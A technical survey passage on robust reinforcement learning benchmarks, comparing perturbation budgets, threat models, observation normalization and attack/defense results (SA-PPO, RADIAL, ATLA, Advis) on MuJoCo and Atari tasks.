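# Inconsistent threat models and perturbation budgets in robust reinforcement learning benchmarks

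## What a robustness score in reinforcement learning measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Robust reinforcement learning studies how well such a program performs when something disturbs it, such as sensor noise, a change in the friction of a floor, or an opponent who tampers with its data. Papers usually report a robustness score, which is the reward the program still collects while an attacker interferes. Every such score depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, how often and with what knowledge of the program. The threat model includes the perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Papers set these terms differently, so two scores for the same task are often not comparable. Most published comparisons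 concern attacks on sensor data in simulated control tasks and Atari games.

### Agent, policy and return

The learning program is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment. A common test environment is Hopper, a one-legged robot simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the agent earns reward mainly for moving the robot forward without falling. At each time step, the agent receives the robot's state s, eleven numbers that give the positions and velocities of its parts. The agent responds with an action a, the torques to apply at the joints, and the simulator computes a reward and the next state.

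The agent's policy, π, gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. For Hopper, the policy is typically a small neural network that outputs an average action, and the agent draws its actual action from a bell curve around that average. An episode is one run of the task, from the starting position until the robot falls or time runs out. The return is the total reward of an episode, called the nominal return when there is no attack and the attacked return under a stated attack.

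Formally, a task of this kind is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, probabilities p(s′|s, a) of reaching the next state s′, and a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The theory uses discounted returns, but experimental scores are undiscounted totals per episode.

### An observation attack, step by step

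In an observation attack the agent's sensor data change and the world stays as it was. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, illustrate this with a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS reading and crashes into a wall. In Hopper, one step under attack runs as follows:

1. The simulator holds the true state s.
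2. The attacker picks an altered observation ŝ from the perturbation set B(s), which contains every observation that the threat model permits at s.
3. The agent receives ŝ in place of s and draws its action from π(a|ŝ).
4. The simulator applies this action to the true state s, computes the reward, and moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a).

The attacker never pushes the robot. All the damage comes from actions that would have suited ŝ and do not suit s.

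Zhang and colleagues named this model the state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. It adds the map B to an ordinary MDP, giving the tuple (S, A, B, R, p, γ), and includes an attacker ν that assigns each state s some ν(s) in B(s). Their analysis assumes ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Older models of robustness put the disturbance elsewhere. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities take their worst values, as when the robot's body is heavier than expected. In a two-player game, an opponent's moves alter the true state.

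For their experiments the authors chose the perturbation set

B(s) = {ŝ : ||ŝ − s||∞ ≤ ε},

where the ℓ∞ norm ||·||∞ is the largest absolute difference in any one coordinate. With ε = 0.075, the attacker may move each of Hopper's eleven numbers up or down by as much as 0.075, all of them at once. B(s) is then an eleven-dimensional cube with sides of 0.15 around the true state, measured in normalized units (roughly, standard deviations of each coordinate).

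A three-state example in the same paper shows how much the choice of B matters. An agent that picks the right one of two actions in each state earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100 at γ = 0.99. If B lets the attacker present any state as any other, the attacker can make this policy choose wrongly every time, and its return falls to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and acts at random earns 50 with or without the attack, so the attack reverses the ranking of the two policies. Under attack, a third policy, which takes the same action everywhere, earns 0 from one starting state and 100 from the other two. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that an SA-MDP need not have a policy that is best from every state.

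### The defenses and the attacks

Most of the defenses that recur in the comparisons modify PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training algorithm. "Vanilla" PPO is the algorithm without a defense. SA-PPO, from the 2020 paper, adds to the training loss the penalty

κ · Σ max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where the maximum runs over all ŝ in B(s), the sum over the states visited in training, D measures how far two distributions of actions differ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, call this penalty SA-Reg. They describe several later defenses alongside one of their own, Advis. RADIAL, in their account, minimizes an upper bound on the PPO loss under perturbation, on the assumption that the attack makes good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as B(s) allows. WocaR-RL trains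 an extra network to estimate the lowest return that can follow each action under attack, and favors actions for which that estimate is high.

Other defenses train the agent against an attacker that is also learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), which updates the agent and the attacker in turn, each against the current version of the other. PA-ATLA also alternates these updates but uses the PA-AD attacker described below.

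The attacks range from blind noise to attackers with a training run of their own:

- Random noise shifts each observation by a random amount within B(s).
- The critic attack uses the value function that the agent learned in training, its "critic", and follows the gradient toward an observation that should trigger a low-value action. PPO learns the value of states only, so against PPO the attack looks for an ŝ that has a low value itself, which need not provoke a bad action in s.
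- MAD (maximal action difference) looks for the ŝ that changes the agent's action most, whether or not the change does harm.
- RS (Robust Sarsa) trains a new value function for the finished policy, with an added term that keeps the function from reacting to tiny changes of action, and then follows its gradient.
- SA-RL trains the attacker by reinforcement learning: whenever the agent receives a reward r, the attacker receives −r.
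- PA-AD learns in the same way which action would hurt the agent most, then uses a gradient to find an ŝ that pushes the agent toward that action.

RS, SA-RL and PA-AD are learned attackers, and their strength depends on hyperparameters such as the learning rate. An attacker configuration is one setting of these hyperparameters.

### Why an attacked return is only an upper estimate

The quantity of interest is the worst-case return, the lowest return that any permitted attacker could cause. Write J(π, ν) for the expected return of policy π under attacker ν. An experiment tries a finite list of attackers, and the minimum over a part of a set cannot lie below the minimum over the whole:

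min J(π, ν) over the tested attackers ≥ min J(π, ν) over all permitted attackers.

A better attacker can only lower the left side. Zhang and colleagues' results for vanilla PPO on Hopper show the size of the effect. Each entry is the average over 50 episodes, plus or minus the standard deviation, and RS+MAD combines the RS and MAD attacks.

| Environment | ε | Method | No attack | Random | Critic | MAD | RS | RS+MAD | Best attack |
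|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | PPO (vanilla) | 3167.6 ± 541.6 | 2915.2 ± 677.7 | 1799.0 ± 935.2 | 1505.2 ± 382.0 | 779.4 ± 33.2 | 733.8 ± 44.6 | 733 |

If the agent had been tested with random noise alone, the reported loss would have been 8 percent. The strongest of the five attacks causes a loss of 77 percent. A year later, in the ATLA paper, Zhang and colleagues used the SA-RL attack at the same ε on a vanilla PPO agent with the same nominal return of 3167, and its return fell to 636.

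The inequality holds for expected returns, but a mean over 50 episodes has some sampling error. Taking the lowest of many noisy means also biases the result slightly downward. The standard error of the 733.8 in the table is about 6 points, which is negligible compared with the gaps between attacks.

In principle, the true minimum can be computed, because finding the strongest attacker against a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP. The attacker's actions are the altered observations, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. A computer can solve this MDP exactly when there are only a handful of states. Hopper's states are continuous, so SA-RL trains a neural network to approximate the solution, with no guarantee of finding the strongest attacker. The 2021 paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks for this reason.

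A bound from below would require a proof about every permitted attacker. The 2020 paper contains one: the value a policy loses to the strongest attacker is at most α times the largest total variation distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ), a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. The constant is

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|.

This theorem motivates the SA-PPO penalty, but it is far too loose to certify a score. At γ = 0.99, the value used for PPO in the paper, α is 19,802 times the largest possible reward. A discounted return always lies between −100 and +100 times that reward, so the bound rules out nothing unless the distance stays below about 0.01.

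Proofs about single actions are easier to obtain. In the Atari game Pong, which has few discrete actions, Zhang and colleagues could prove for every frame of their test episodes that no permitted perturbation changed the agent's action, so the return of those episodes could not change either. If the proof fails at n steps and m actions remain possible at each, a complete check must examine up to mⁿ trajectories (the paper writes this as nᵐ). For continuous actions, as in Hopper, they could bound how far a perturbation moves an action but not how much reward would be lost as a result.

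Defenses are hard to rank by upper estimates. If one defense keeps a return of 1,500 under attack and another keeps 1,200, the first may be more robust, or the attacker's training may have gone badly against it. Andam and colleagues ran 432 configurations of PA-AD against each of six defenses and found that the strongest 5 percent against one defense overlapped little with the strongest 5 percent against another. A configuration tuned on one agent and reused on a second can therefore make the second look more robust than it is.

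### The choices behind one number

A reader needs to know at least nine things to interpret an attacked return or repeat the experiment. The last column shows whether each one can be found in the Hopper row above, without its caption or the surrounding text.

| Choice | What the authors have to fix | Present in the Hopper row? |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Whether the attacker alters observations, actions or the environment itself | No |
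| Norm | How changes in several coordinates combine into one size | No |
| Unit | Whether ε refers to raw or normalized values | No |
| Size | The value of ε | Yes, 0.075 |
| Frequency | The time steps at which the attacker may act | No |
| Attacker knowledge | Whether the attacker has the policy's weights or can only watch it act | Only by implication, from the names of the attacks |
| Environment version | The release of the simulator and the task | No, only "Hopper" |
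| Attacker search | How many configurations the authors tried, and how they chose among them | No, only the names of the attacks |
| Summary statistic | Mean, median or minimum, and over which episodes, attackers and trained agents | In part: the lowest of five averages |

The text of the 2020 paper gives much of what the row leaves out. The attacker alters observations within an ℓ∞ ball on normalized states, the definition of ν lets it act at every step, and the paper describes its attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has access to the agent's internals. The row gives the budget as ε = 0.075, but an appendix table reprints the same RS result for this agent, 779.4 ± 33.2, with ε = 0.05. The 2021 paper uses 0.075 for Hopper, so 0.05 is probably the error. A reader who relied on the appendix would think the attack did the same damage with a budget one third smaller.

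Andam and colleagues write that the existing code for these methods depends on the old "-v2" MuJoCo tasks, which nobody maintains any longer. They ran their own comparison on Hopper-v5.

The attacker search has also grown. For RS, the 2020 paper trained several value functions and reported the most damaging one. The 2021 paper reports 30 settings for RS and adds between 100 and 200 SA-RL attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, including repeated training runs of the same PA-AD configuration. Because an extra attacker can lower the minimum score but never raise it, an agent tested in 2026 faced a harder test than one tested in 2020 at the same nominal ε.

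The "± 44.6" beside the attacked return is the spread across episodes of one trained agent. It does not measure how much the result would change if the agent were retrained, and in reinforcement learning that variation is often large. To account for it, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained 21 agents per method and reported the one with median robustness. Andam and colleagues trained three agents per method and averaged the middle half of the episode returns. Across attackers, they report both the minimum and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over a stated worst fraction of the attackers. The choice of statistic can change which agent ranks first. Among five agents that they tested against the 432 PA-AD configurations, the agent with the highest mean and median return was one that some attackers reduced to almost nothing.

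## How large a perturbation each study allows

Results tables usually list the perturbation budget ε beside the score. The same few values recur for the common robot tasks: 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d (a two-legged walker) and 0.15 for HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). These values come from two papers by Zhang and colleagues, the 2020 SA-MDP paper and the 2021 paper that introduced ATLA. Budgets in other studies differ by large factors, sometimes for the same task.

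The 2020 paper contains three sets of experiments, one for each training algorithm to which it added its penalty. Besides SA-PPO, there is SA-DDPG, built on DDPG, whose policy outputs one definite action in each state. SA-DQN is built on DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the return of each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADIAL and tested its agents at three budgets per task. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) returned to one budget per task. It proposes RaC ("robustness as a constraint"), a family of methods that adjust the weight of the robustness penalty during training.

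All the budgets in the table limit the ℓ∞ norm. The MuJoCo rows use the unit from the 2020 paper, whose values or code the later papers reused. For games, a pixel step is 1/255 of the range from black to white.

| Experiments | Unit | ε in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, 2020 | Normalized state | Hopper 0.075; Walker2d 0.05; Humanoid 0.075 |
| SA-DDPG, 2020 | Normalized state | Hopper 0.075; Walker2d 0.05; Ant 0.2; InvertedPendulum 0.3; Reacher 1.5 |
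| SA-DQN, 2020 | Pixel steps | Pong, Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner: 1 |
| ATLA, 2021 | Normalized state | Hopper 0.075; Walker2d 0.05; Ant 0.15; HalfCheetah 0.15 |
| RADIAL on MuJoCo, 2021 | Normalized state | Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah: 0.0375, 0.075 and 0.15 |
| RADIAL on Atari, 2021 | Pixel steps | Pong, Freeway, BankHeist, RoadRunner: 1, 3 and 5 |
| RADIAL on ProcGen, 2021 | Pixel steps | Fruitbot, CoinRun, Jumper: 1, 3 and 5 |
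| RaC, 2026 | Normalized state | Hopper 0.075; Walker2d 0.05; HalfCheetah 0.15 |

The budget for the same four Atari games varies from 1 to 5 pixel steps, or from 0.4 to 2 percent of the brightness range. Among the robot tasks, the budget for Reacher, a jointed arm, is 30 times that for Walker2d.

### Where the 2020 values came from

According to the 2020 paper, B(s) should contain states close to s, for instance those within a sensor's error, so that the altered observation is inaccurate but still meaningful. Its experimental section gives the budgets without relating them to any sensor. The Reacher budget is 1.5 standard deviations per coordinate, which is hard to describe as a small measurement error. Random noise of that size lowers the return of an undefended DDPG agent from −4.37 to −8.71.

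The results suggest that the DDPG budgets may have been chosen to be large enough to break an ordinary agent and small enough for a defended one to survive, though the paper does not state this. Under the strongest of five attacks, undefended DDPG agents lost 58 percent of their return on Walker2d, 82 percent on Hopper, 90 percent on Ant and 91 percent on InvertedPendulum, a task of balancing a pole. One version of the defended agent, SA-DDPG, kept the full 1,000 points on InvertedPendulum. The Atari budget has a more natural origin, since one pixel step is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can record. It was also enough to lower an undefended DQN agent's score on Pong from the highest possible, 21, to the lowest, −21.

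A year later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they had set ε similarly to the earlier paper, but they lowered Ant from 0.2 to 0.15 and added HalfCheetah, which is not in the 2020 tables, at 0.15. In 2026, Andam and colleagues described the budgets for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah as standard, citing the 2020 paper, RADIAL and WocaR-RL. The budgets are less uniform than "standard" suggests, because the 2020 paper has no HalfCheetah results and the RADIAL comparison has no test at 0.05 on Walker2d.

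### Training at the budget of the test

A defense such as SA-PPO also needs a value of ε during training, because its penalty depends on the worst observation within B(s). In the 2020 experiments, the training ε ended at the test value. For SA-PPO, it rose from 0 to that value over the first three quarters of training and then stayed there. SA-DDPG was trained for a million steps without the penalty, then ε rose over the next half million steps and stayed at the test value for another half million. SA-DQN followed a similar schedule.

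This arrangement favors the defense, because the penalty asks for stable actions inside the cube that the attacker will later use and asks for nothing outside it. How hard the penalty presses also depends on ε. Take a policy with a single action, drawn from a bell curve with mean μ(s) and fixed spread σ. The penalty at s is then

max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))² / 2σ², over all ŝ in B(s).

If μ is close to linear within the cube, with slope wᵢ in coordinate i, the attacker does best by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its slope. The penalty becomes

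ε² (Σ|wᵢ|)² / 2σ².

In SA-PPO, the penalty weighted by κ grows with the square of the perturbation budget ε. At the same κ, an agent trained with ε = 0.075 faces a penalty 2.25 times as large as one trained with ε = 0.05. The two agents therefore have different incentives to trade nominal return for stability, even though a table would list both as SA-PPO.

Oikarinen and colleagues raised RADIAL's training ε on Walker2d from 0.05 to 0.075, saying this allowed a better comparison across attacks of different sizes. They also used 0.075 for training on Hopper, but 0.15 on HalfCheetah. The tests at 0.15 therefore used twice the training budget for Walker2d and Hopper but the same budget for HalfCheetah.

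The test budget can also affect which agent is reported. Andam and colleagues trained agents with many hyperparameter settings, kept those with good nominal returns, and then discarded any that did badly against 40 RS attackers. They ran the full set of attacks on the remaining agents and reported the one with the best return under attack. With one ε per task, this procedure selects for robustness at that ε.

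In Pong, a result at the training budget can be a poor predictor of performance at larger budgets. Oikarinen and colleagues retested SA-DQN, which was trained at 1 pixel step, and confirmed that no perturbation of that size could change any of its actions. The agent still scored a perfect 21 at 3 pixel steps, but at 5 it averaged −19.75, close to the lowest possible score.

### RADIAL's factor of five

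Oikarinen and colleagues claim that their agents resist "up to 5× stronger adversarial perturbations better than existing works". The factor of 5 applies to image-based games. It is the ratio of their largest test budget, 5 pixel steps, to the 1 pixel step used both to train their Atari agents and to test the agents in the SA-DQN paper. On the robot tasks, their largest test budget was at most twice the training budget, though for Walker2d it was three times the 2020 test budget.

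For the games, the attack was PGD (projected gradient descent), applied to every frame. PGD follows the gradient for a fixed number of steps, ten in this case, toward an image that makes the agent change its action, and keeps the result within the budget. These are the average returns over 20 runs on the four Atari games:

| Game | SA-DQN, no attack | SA-DQN, 5 pixel steps | RADIAL-DQN, no attack | RADIAL-DQN, 5 pixel steps |
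|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 1,237.6 | 1,130.0 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 27.65 | 33.2 | 29.1 |
| Pong | 21.0 | −19.75 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | 45,870 | 3,350 | 44,495 | 23,820 |

RADIAL has a large advantage on Pong and RoadRunner. On BankHeist the gap is 52.5 points with a standard error of about 52, so the two agents are hard to tell apart. On Freeway RADIAL is clearly ahead, but only by 1.45 points, and SA-DQN keeps a larger share of its nominal return. SA-DQN therefore also largely withstands a fivefold perturbation in two of the four games, although its own paper tested it only at one step. The factor of five is the increase in the tested perturbation, not the ratio between the budgets at which the two defenses fail.

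The claim also compares RADIAL with RS-DQN, an older defense. RS-DQN's code and models had not been released, so Oikarinen and colleagues could only copy its published scores at 1 pixel step, and there is no comparison at 3 or 5 steps. On ProcGen, a suite of games with automatically generated levels, they compared RADIAL only with undefended PPO. On unseen Fruitbot levels, RADIAL's return fell only from 26.08 without an attack to 25.81 at 5 pixel steps, while PPO's fell from 26.09 to 8.51.

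The main weakness of the evidence is that the PGD attack tries to change the agent's action without checking whether the new action is worse. Oikarinen and colleagues saw returns rise under attack in some games, which they took as a sign that PGD is weak. They therefore proposed a second measure, the greedy worst-case reward. At each frame, it computes bounds on the network's outputs for all permitted perturbations, lists every action the agent might then choose, and plays the one the agent rates lowest.

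The two measures can give very different scores. At 1 pixel step, SA-DQN scored 44,300 on RoadRunner under PGD and 0 on the greedy measure. Because the bounds are loose, the greedy measure may count actions that no real perturbation could trigger. The score of 0 therefore does not prove that a successful attack exists, though the PGD score does not rule one out either. RADIAL-DQN scored 45,770 on the greedy measure in the same game, but the published results include that measure only at 1 pixel step and use PGD alone at 5 steps.

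### Rankings at different budgets

A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a policy's worst-case return can only stay the same or fall as ε grows. But the returns of two policies may fall at different rates, so their ranking can depend on the largest ε tested. This happens in several of the RADIAL results. In the table, the attack is MAD for HalfCheetah and PGD for the two games. A3C, like PPO, is a training algorithm that learns action probabilities directly.

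| Task and test budgets | Agent | No attack | Smallest ε | Middle ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.0375, 0.075, 0.15) | PPO | 5,566 | 5,518 | 5,179 | 1,484 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |
| BankHeist (1, 3, 5 pixel steps) | A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 535 | 115 |
| | RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 949 | 712 |
| RoadRunner (1, 3, 5 pixel steps) | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
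| | RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

On HalfCheetah, the ranking reverses between ε = 0.075 and ε = 0.15. At 0.075 undefended PPO leads, followed by RADIAL and SA-PPO; at 0.15 SA-PPO leads and PPO comes last. PPO's drop is far larger than the sampling error, but SA-PPO's lead over RADIAL at 0.15 is only 1.3 standard errors. SA-PPO's nominal return is a quarter lower than PPO's, but its return barely falls under perturbations up to 0.15, the budget used in its training. A paper that tested only at 0.075 would therefore report that SA-PPO lowers return by 1,000 points and gives no protection, while one that tested only at 0.15 would report that it nearly triples the return under attack.

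Oikarinen and colleagues conclude from these results, which are based on the MAD attack, that HalfCheetah is naturally robust up to 0.075. In the ATLA paper's tests at 0.15, an undefended PPO agent had a return of 1,836 under MAD, but only 489 under RS and −660 under SA-RL, where the negative return means the robot ran backward. PPO's lead at 0.075 might therefore disappear under a learned attacker.

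The ranking of agents does not always change with the budget. On Hopper and Walker2d, RADIAL had a higher average than SA-PPO at all three budgets, although its lead was often within the sampling error. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues also attacked PPO and SA-PPO at a range of budgets, and SA-PPO did better at every one. Testing at a single ε can be enough to separate a defended agent from an undefended one that fails at small budgets. It is less reliable for ranking two defenses trained with different budgets, or for tasks such as HalfCheetah, where the undefended agent withstands small perturbations.

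### Whether to keep the inherited budgets

Andam and colleagues used the established budgets to keep their results comparable with earlier evaluations. A fixed convention also prevents authors from choosing the ε at which their own method looks best. The inherited values were not necessary for the comparison within their paper, because they trained and attacked all eight methods themselves, and any shared ε would have given a fair ranking at that ε. The convention mainly helps readers who want to compare the new scores with those from 2020 or 2021, and that comparison also requires the other parts of the threat model to match.

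In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) take the opposing view that these numbers do not measure harm. They object that researchers often pick the budget empirically, without linking it directly to the loss in performance. A value that suits one task or training algorithm may not suit another. They trained a PPO agent on Hopper and added a constant to one coordinate of its observation at a time. Shifting the robot's angle by 0.4 gave a return of 3,583.8, compared with 3,547.9 without noise. The same shift in the torso's angular velocity reduced the return to 414.6.

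The RaC results give some support to this objection. The agents with the best worst-case scores in that paper lost 4 percent of their nominal return on HalfCheetah, 17 percent on Walker2d and 43 percent on Hopper, although the budget for HalfCheetah was twice the budget for Hopper. The training rule for the Hopper agent was meant to keep the loss to 20 percent or less. A reader could not have worked out from the ε in the table which of the three tests was the hardest.

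Chen and colleagues would instead set a limit on the loss in return and look for the largest perturbation set that keeps the loss within that limit. This makes the budget easier to interpret, but a robust agent would face a larger set than a fragile one. Their returns under attack could then not be compared directly, so the size of the set would have to serve as the score.

Testing at several budgets, including the conventional ε, would give readers the score at that value and also show how much perturbation an agent tolerates before it loses, say, a fifth of its return. The obstacle is the amount of computation that learned attackers require. Andam and colleagues needed about 1,382 processor-hours to attack one method on one task at one ε, and about 33,000 for eight methods on three tasks. Repeating every attack at two more budgets would bring the total to nearly 100,000.

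## Observation normalization and the units of the budget

Zhang and colleagues apply their MuJoCo budgets to normalized observations. Normalization rescales each sensor reading so that positions, angles and speeds have a similar spread, which usually makes a neural network easier to train. The physical size of an attack therefore depends on the scaling factors, which can differ between agents.

### From standard deviations to millimeters

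PPO code typically keeps a running mean μᵢ and a running standard deviation σᵢ for each coordinate i of the observation. It updates both with every state that the agent visits in training. When the n-th state arrives, the mean changes to

μᵢ + (sᵢ − μᵢ)/n,

and σᵢ² is the average squared distance from the mean so far. The policy network does not receive sᵢ itself but

zᵢ = (sᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

which the code then clips to a fixed range. Zhang and colleagues clipped states to the range from −10 to 10.

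An attacker with budget ε may replace z with any ẑ for which |ẑᵢ − zᵢ| ≤ ε in every coordinate. Leaving the clip aside, ẑᵢ corresponds to a physical reading ŝᵢ, with ẑᵢ = (ŝᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. Subtracting the two equations cancels the mean:

ẑᵢ − zᵢ = (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)/σᵢ, and therefore |ŝᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ εσᵢ.

The attacker may thus move coordinate i by up to εσᵢ in its physical unit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one Hopper agent bounds and its body height has a standard deviation of 0.10 m over training, while a second agent shuffles and its height has a standard deviation of 0.02 m. A results table would list both agents at ε = 0.075, but the attacker may alter the first agent's height reading by up to 7.5 mm and the second's by up to 1.5 mm.

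### Agents with different training histories

An agent that moves little therefore faces a smaller physical disturbance. This matters if the score is meant to predict how the agent would cope with a real sensor. A height sensor error of 5 mm is within the tested range for the bounding agent but more than three times the tested range for the shuffling one. The two scores therefore describe performance under different physical errors, although the shuffling agent's test was not necessarily easier, since its policy may react to smaller differences in height.

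The running σᵢ also covers all of training, including the early falls. If an agent spent half its training shuffling (σ = 0.02 m) and half bounding (σ = 0.10 m) around the same average height, its overall σ would be √((0.02² + 0.10²)/2), or about 0.072 m, and the attacker could alter the height by up to 5.4 mm. Two agents with the same final gait can face different disturbances because one took longer to learn it. Defenses may also shift σᵢ. ATLA agents train under attack, so they probably visit a wider range of states, while a penalty that favors a cautious gait may narrow the range.

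The Advis paper gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Andam and colleagues tested six defenses on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.15. Without an attack, the WocaR-RL agent had a return of 5,666 and the RADIAL agent 4,054. Return in this task comes mostly from forward speed, so the WocaR-RL agent ran about 40 percent faster. If each attack scaled with the agent's own σᵢ, and σᵢ for speed grew in proportion to speed, the attacker could alter the WocaR-RL agent's speed reading by about 40 percent more. This difference is probably too small to explain why its return fell to −89 under the strongest attack while RADIAL's stayed at 4,028. But the best defense, Advis, had a return of 4,111, only 2 percent more than RADIAL, and a modest difference in σᵢ might reverse their order.

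### Coordinates that hardly vary

Some sensor readings barely change during training, such as those from a contact sensor on a part that rarely touches the ground. For such a coordinate, σᵢ is close to zero, and so is the permitted physical change εσᵢ. The network's normalized input can still change by up to ε, as for any other coordinate.

An undefended network may handle this change badly. If a coordinate never varies, zᵢ is always 0. The gradient for a first-layer weight is an error signal times the input, so it is also 0, and the weights on this coordinate keep their random initial values. An attack can then make the coordinate nonzero, which the network was never trained to ignore. SA-PPO's penalty trains these weights because it evaluates the policy at perturbed observations where the coordinate is not 0. Part of SA-PPO's advantage could therefore come from resisting changes too small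 for any physical sensor to register. The size of this effect would depend on how many such coordinates a task has.

A budget in physical units has the opposite problem. If σᵢ is 0.1 mm, a sensor error of 1 mm moves zᵢ by 10, which is the maximum distance from the mean allowed by the clip that Zhang and colleagues use.

### Frozen and updating statistics

Test code can freeze μᵢ and σᵢ at their final training values or keep updating them during the attack. The SA-MDP analysis requires frozen values because its attacker must not change over time. Zhang and colleagues justify this restriction by noting that the network's parameters stay fixed at test time. If the statistics keep updating, the same physical state produces a different z later in the test, so both the policy and the perturbation set change. Freezing the statistics requires saving them with the network's weights.

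Updating the running average during testing has little effect if it gives every past state equal weight. Zhang and colleagues trained their Hopper agents for 2 million steps and tested them for 50 episodes per attack. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the test adds at most 50,000 states, or 2.4 percent of the new total.

The effect is much larger if the normalizer has a short memory, or if the test starts with fresh statistics, and if it also learns from the altered readings. An attacker who always adds the same offset then gains almost nothing, because the running mean absorbs the offset. An attacker who alternates between +ε and −ε widens the measured spread instead. If v is the true variance and the attack is independent of the state, the variance settles where

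σ² = v + ε²σ², which gives σ² = v/(1 − ε²).

At ε = 0.075, this increases σ by only 0.3 percent. At ε = 1 or above, there is no solution because each increase in σ allows a larger physical change, which increases σ again. The budget of 1.5 for Reacher would be in this range, but Zhang and colleagues used fixed scaling factors for that task.

### Attacks before and after clipping

The order of attack and clipping matters only near the ends of the permitted range. Suppose a reading lies 10.5 standard deviations above the mean and the code clips at 10. If the attacker acts before the clip and lowers the value to 10.425, the network still receives 10, so the attack has no effect. After the clip, the attacker can change the 10 to 9.925, or to 10.075, which the network never received in training.

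By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1 percent of a coordinate's training values lie 10 or more standard deviations from the mean, so the two orders give the same result for most readings. The exceptions are rare spikes in coordinates that hardly vary, and states an agent reaches only under attack, such as an unusual fall.

### What the papers say about the unit

Off-policy algorithms, which learn from stored past experience, often use raw observations, as SAC (soft actor-critic) and TD3 (a later variant of DDPG) usually do. If ε applies to raw values, a budget of 0.075 allows changes of up to 7.5 cm in a height and 0.075 m/s in a speed. Compared with a normalized budget, this is a stronger attack on coordinates whose σᵢ is below 1 and a weaker one on coordinates whose σᵢ is above 1. The advantage of a raw budget is that it exposes every agent to the same physical disturbance.

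*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) compares PPO and SAC agents in one table, using the usual budgets from earlier studies. It defines the perturbation set as a ball of radius ε around the true state and lists the values of ε without a unit. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) proposes SortRL, a policy network for discrete-action tasks that limits how fast its outputs can change. It too defines ε as a distance from the clean state without giving a unit.

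| Paper | Agents | Unit of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | PPO | Normalized state |
| | DDPG | Normalized state, scaled by standard deviations from an undefended DDPG agent |
| | DQN | Pixel values between 0 and 1 |
| Nie and colleagues, 2024 | SortRL | None given in the definition; 5/255 serves as an example of strength in video games |
| Nakanishi and colleagues, 2025 | PPO, SAC | None given in the definition or the list of budgets |
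| Andam and colleagues, 2026 (Advis) | PPO | None given in the definition or the description of the experiments |

For the PPO agents in the Advis paper, normalized units are the likely reading, because the budgets come from earlier PPO work. The case is less clear for the SAC agents of Nakanishi and colleagues. Their results for random noise differ sharply between the two algorithms:

| Task | ε | PPO, no attack | PPO, random noise | SAC, no attack | SAC, random noise |
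|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,018 | 3,122 | 3,199 | 3,213 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 3,895 | 3,953 | 5,866 | 5,601 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 5,917 | 5,674 | 10,985 | 6,411 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,628 | 5,586 | 6,583 | 996 |

On Ant, undefended SAC lost 85 percent of its return and undefended PPO lost less than 1 percent under the same nominal noise. Different units could produce this gap. If the noise was added to raw values for SAC and to normalized values for PPO, a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians would receive more than three times as much noise in the SAC test. But SAC may have learned policies that depend on finer corrections, as its much higher speed on HalfCheetah suggests. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

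The unit also affects how to read the results on Hopper, where the strongest attack reduced undefended SAC's return by 7 percent and undefended PPO's by 71 percent. Nakanishi and colleagues link SAC's robustness on such tasks to its training objective, which rewards random variation in the agent's actions. This explanation is plausible, but testing it requires attacks of the same physical size on both algorithms. Comparisons among the SAC agents are more reliable if they all received observations in the same form.

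SortRL's robustness guarantee is measured in the units of the network's input. If no input changes by more than r, no action score changes by more than r, so an action whose score leads by a margin m remains the best under any perturbation smaller than m/2. With normalized inputs, a guaranteed radius of 0.05 would cover 5 mm of height for the bounding agent in the earlier example and 1 mm for the shuffling one.

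### Pixels and stacked frames

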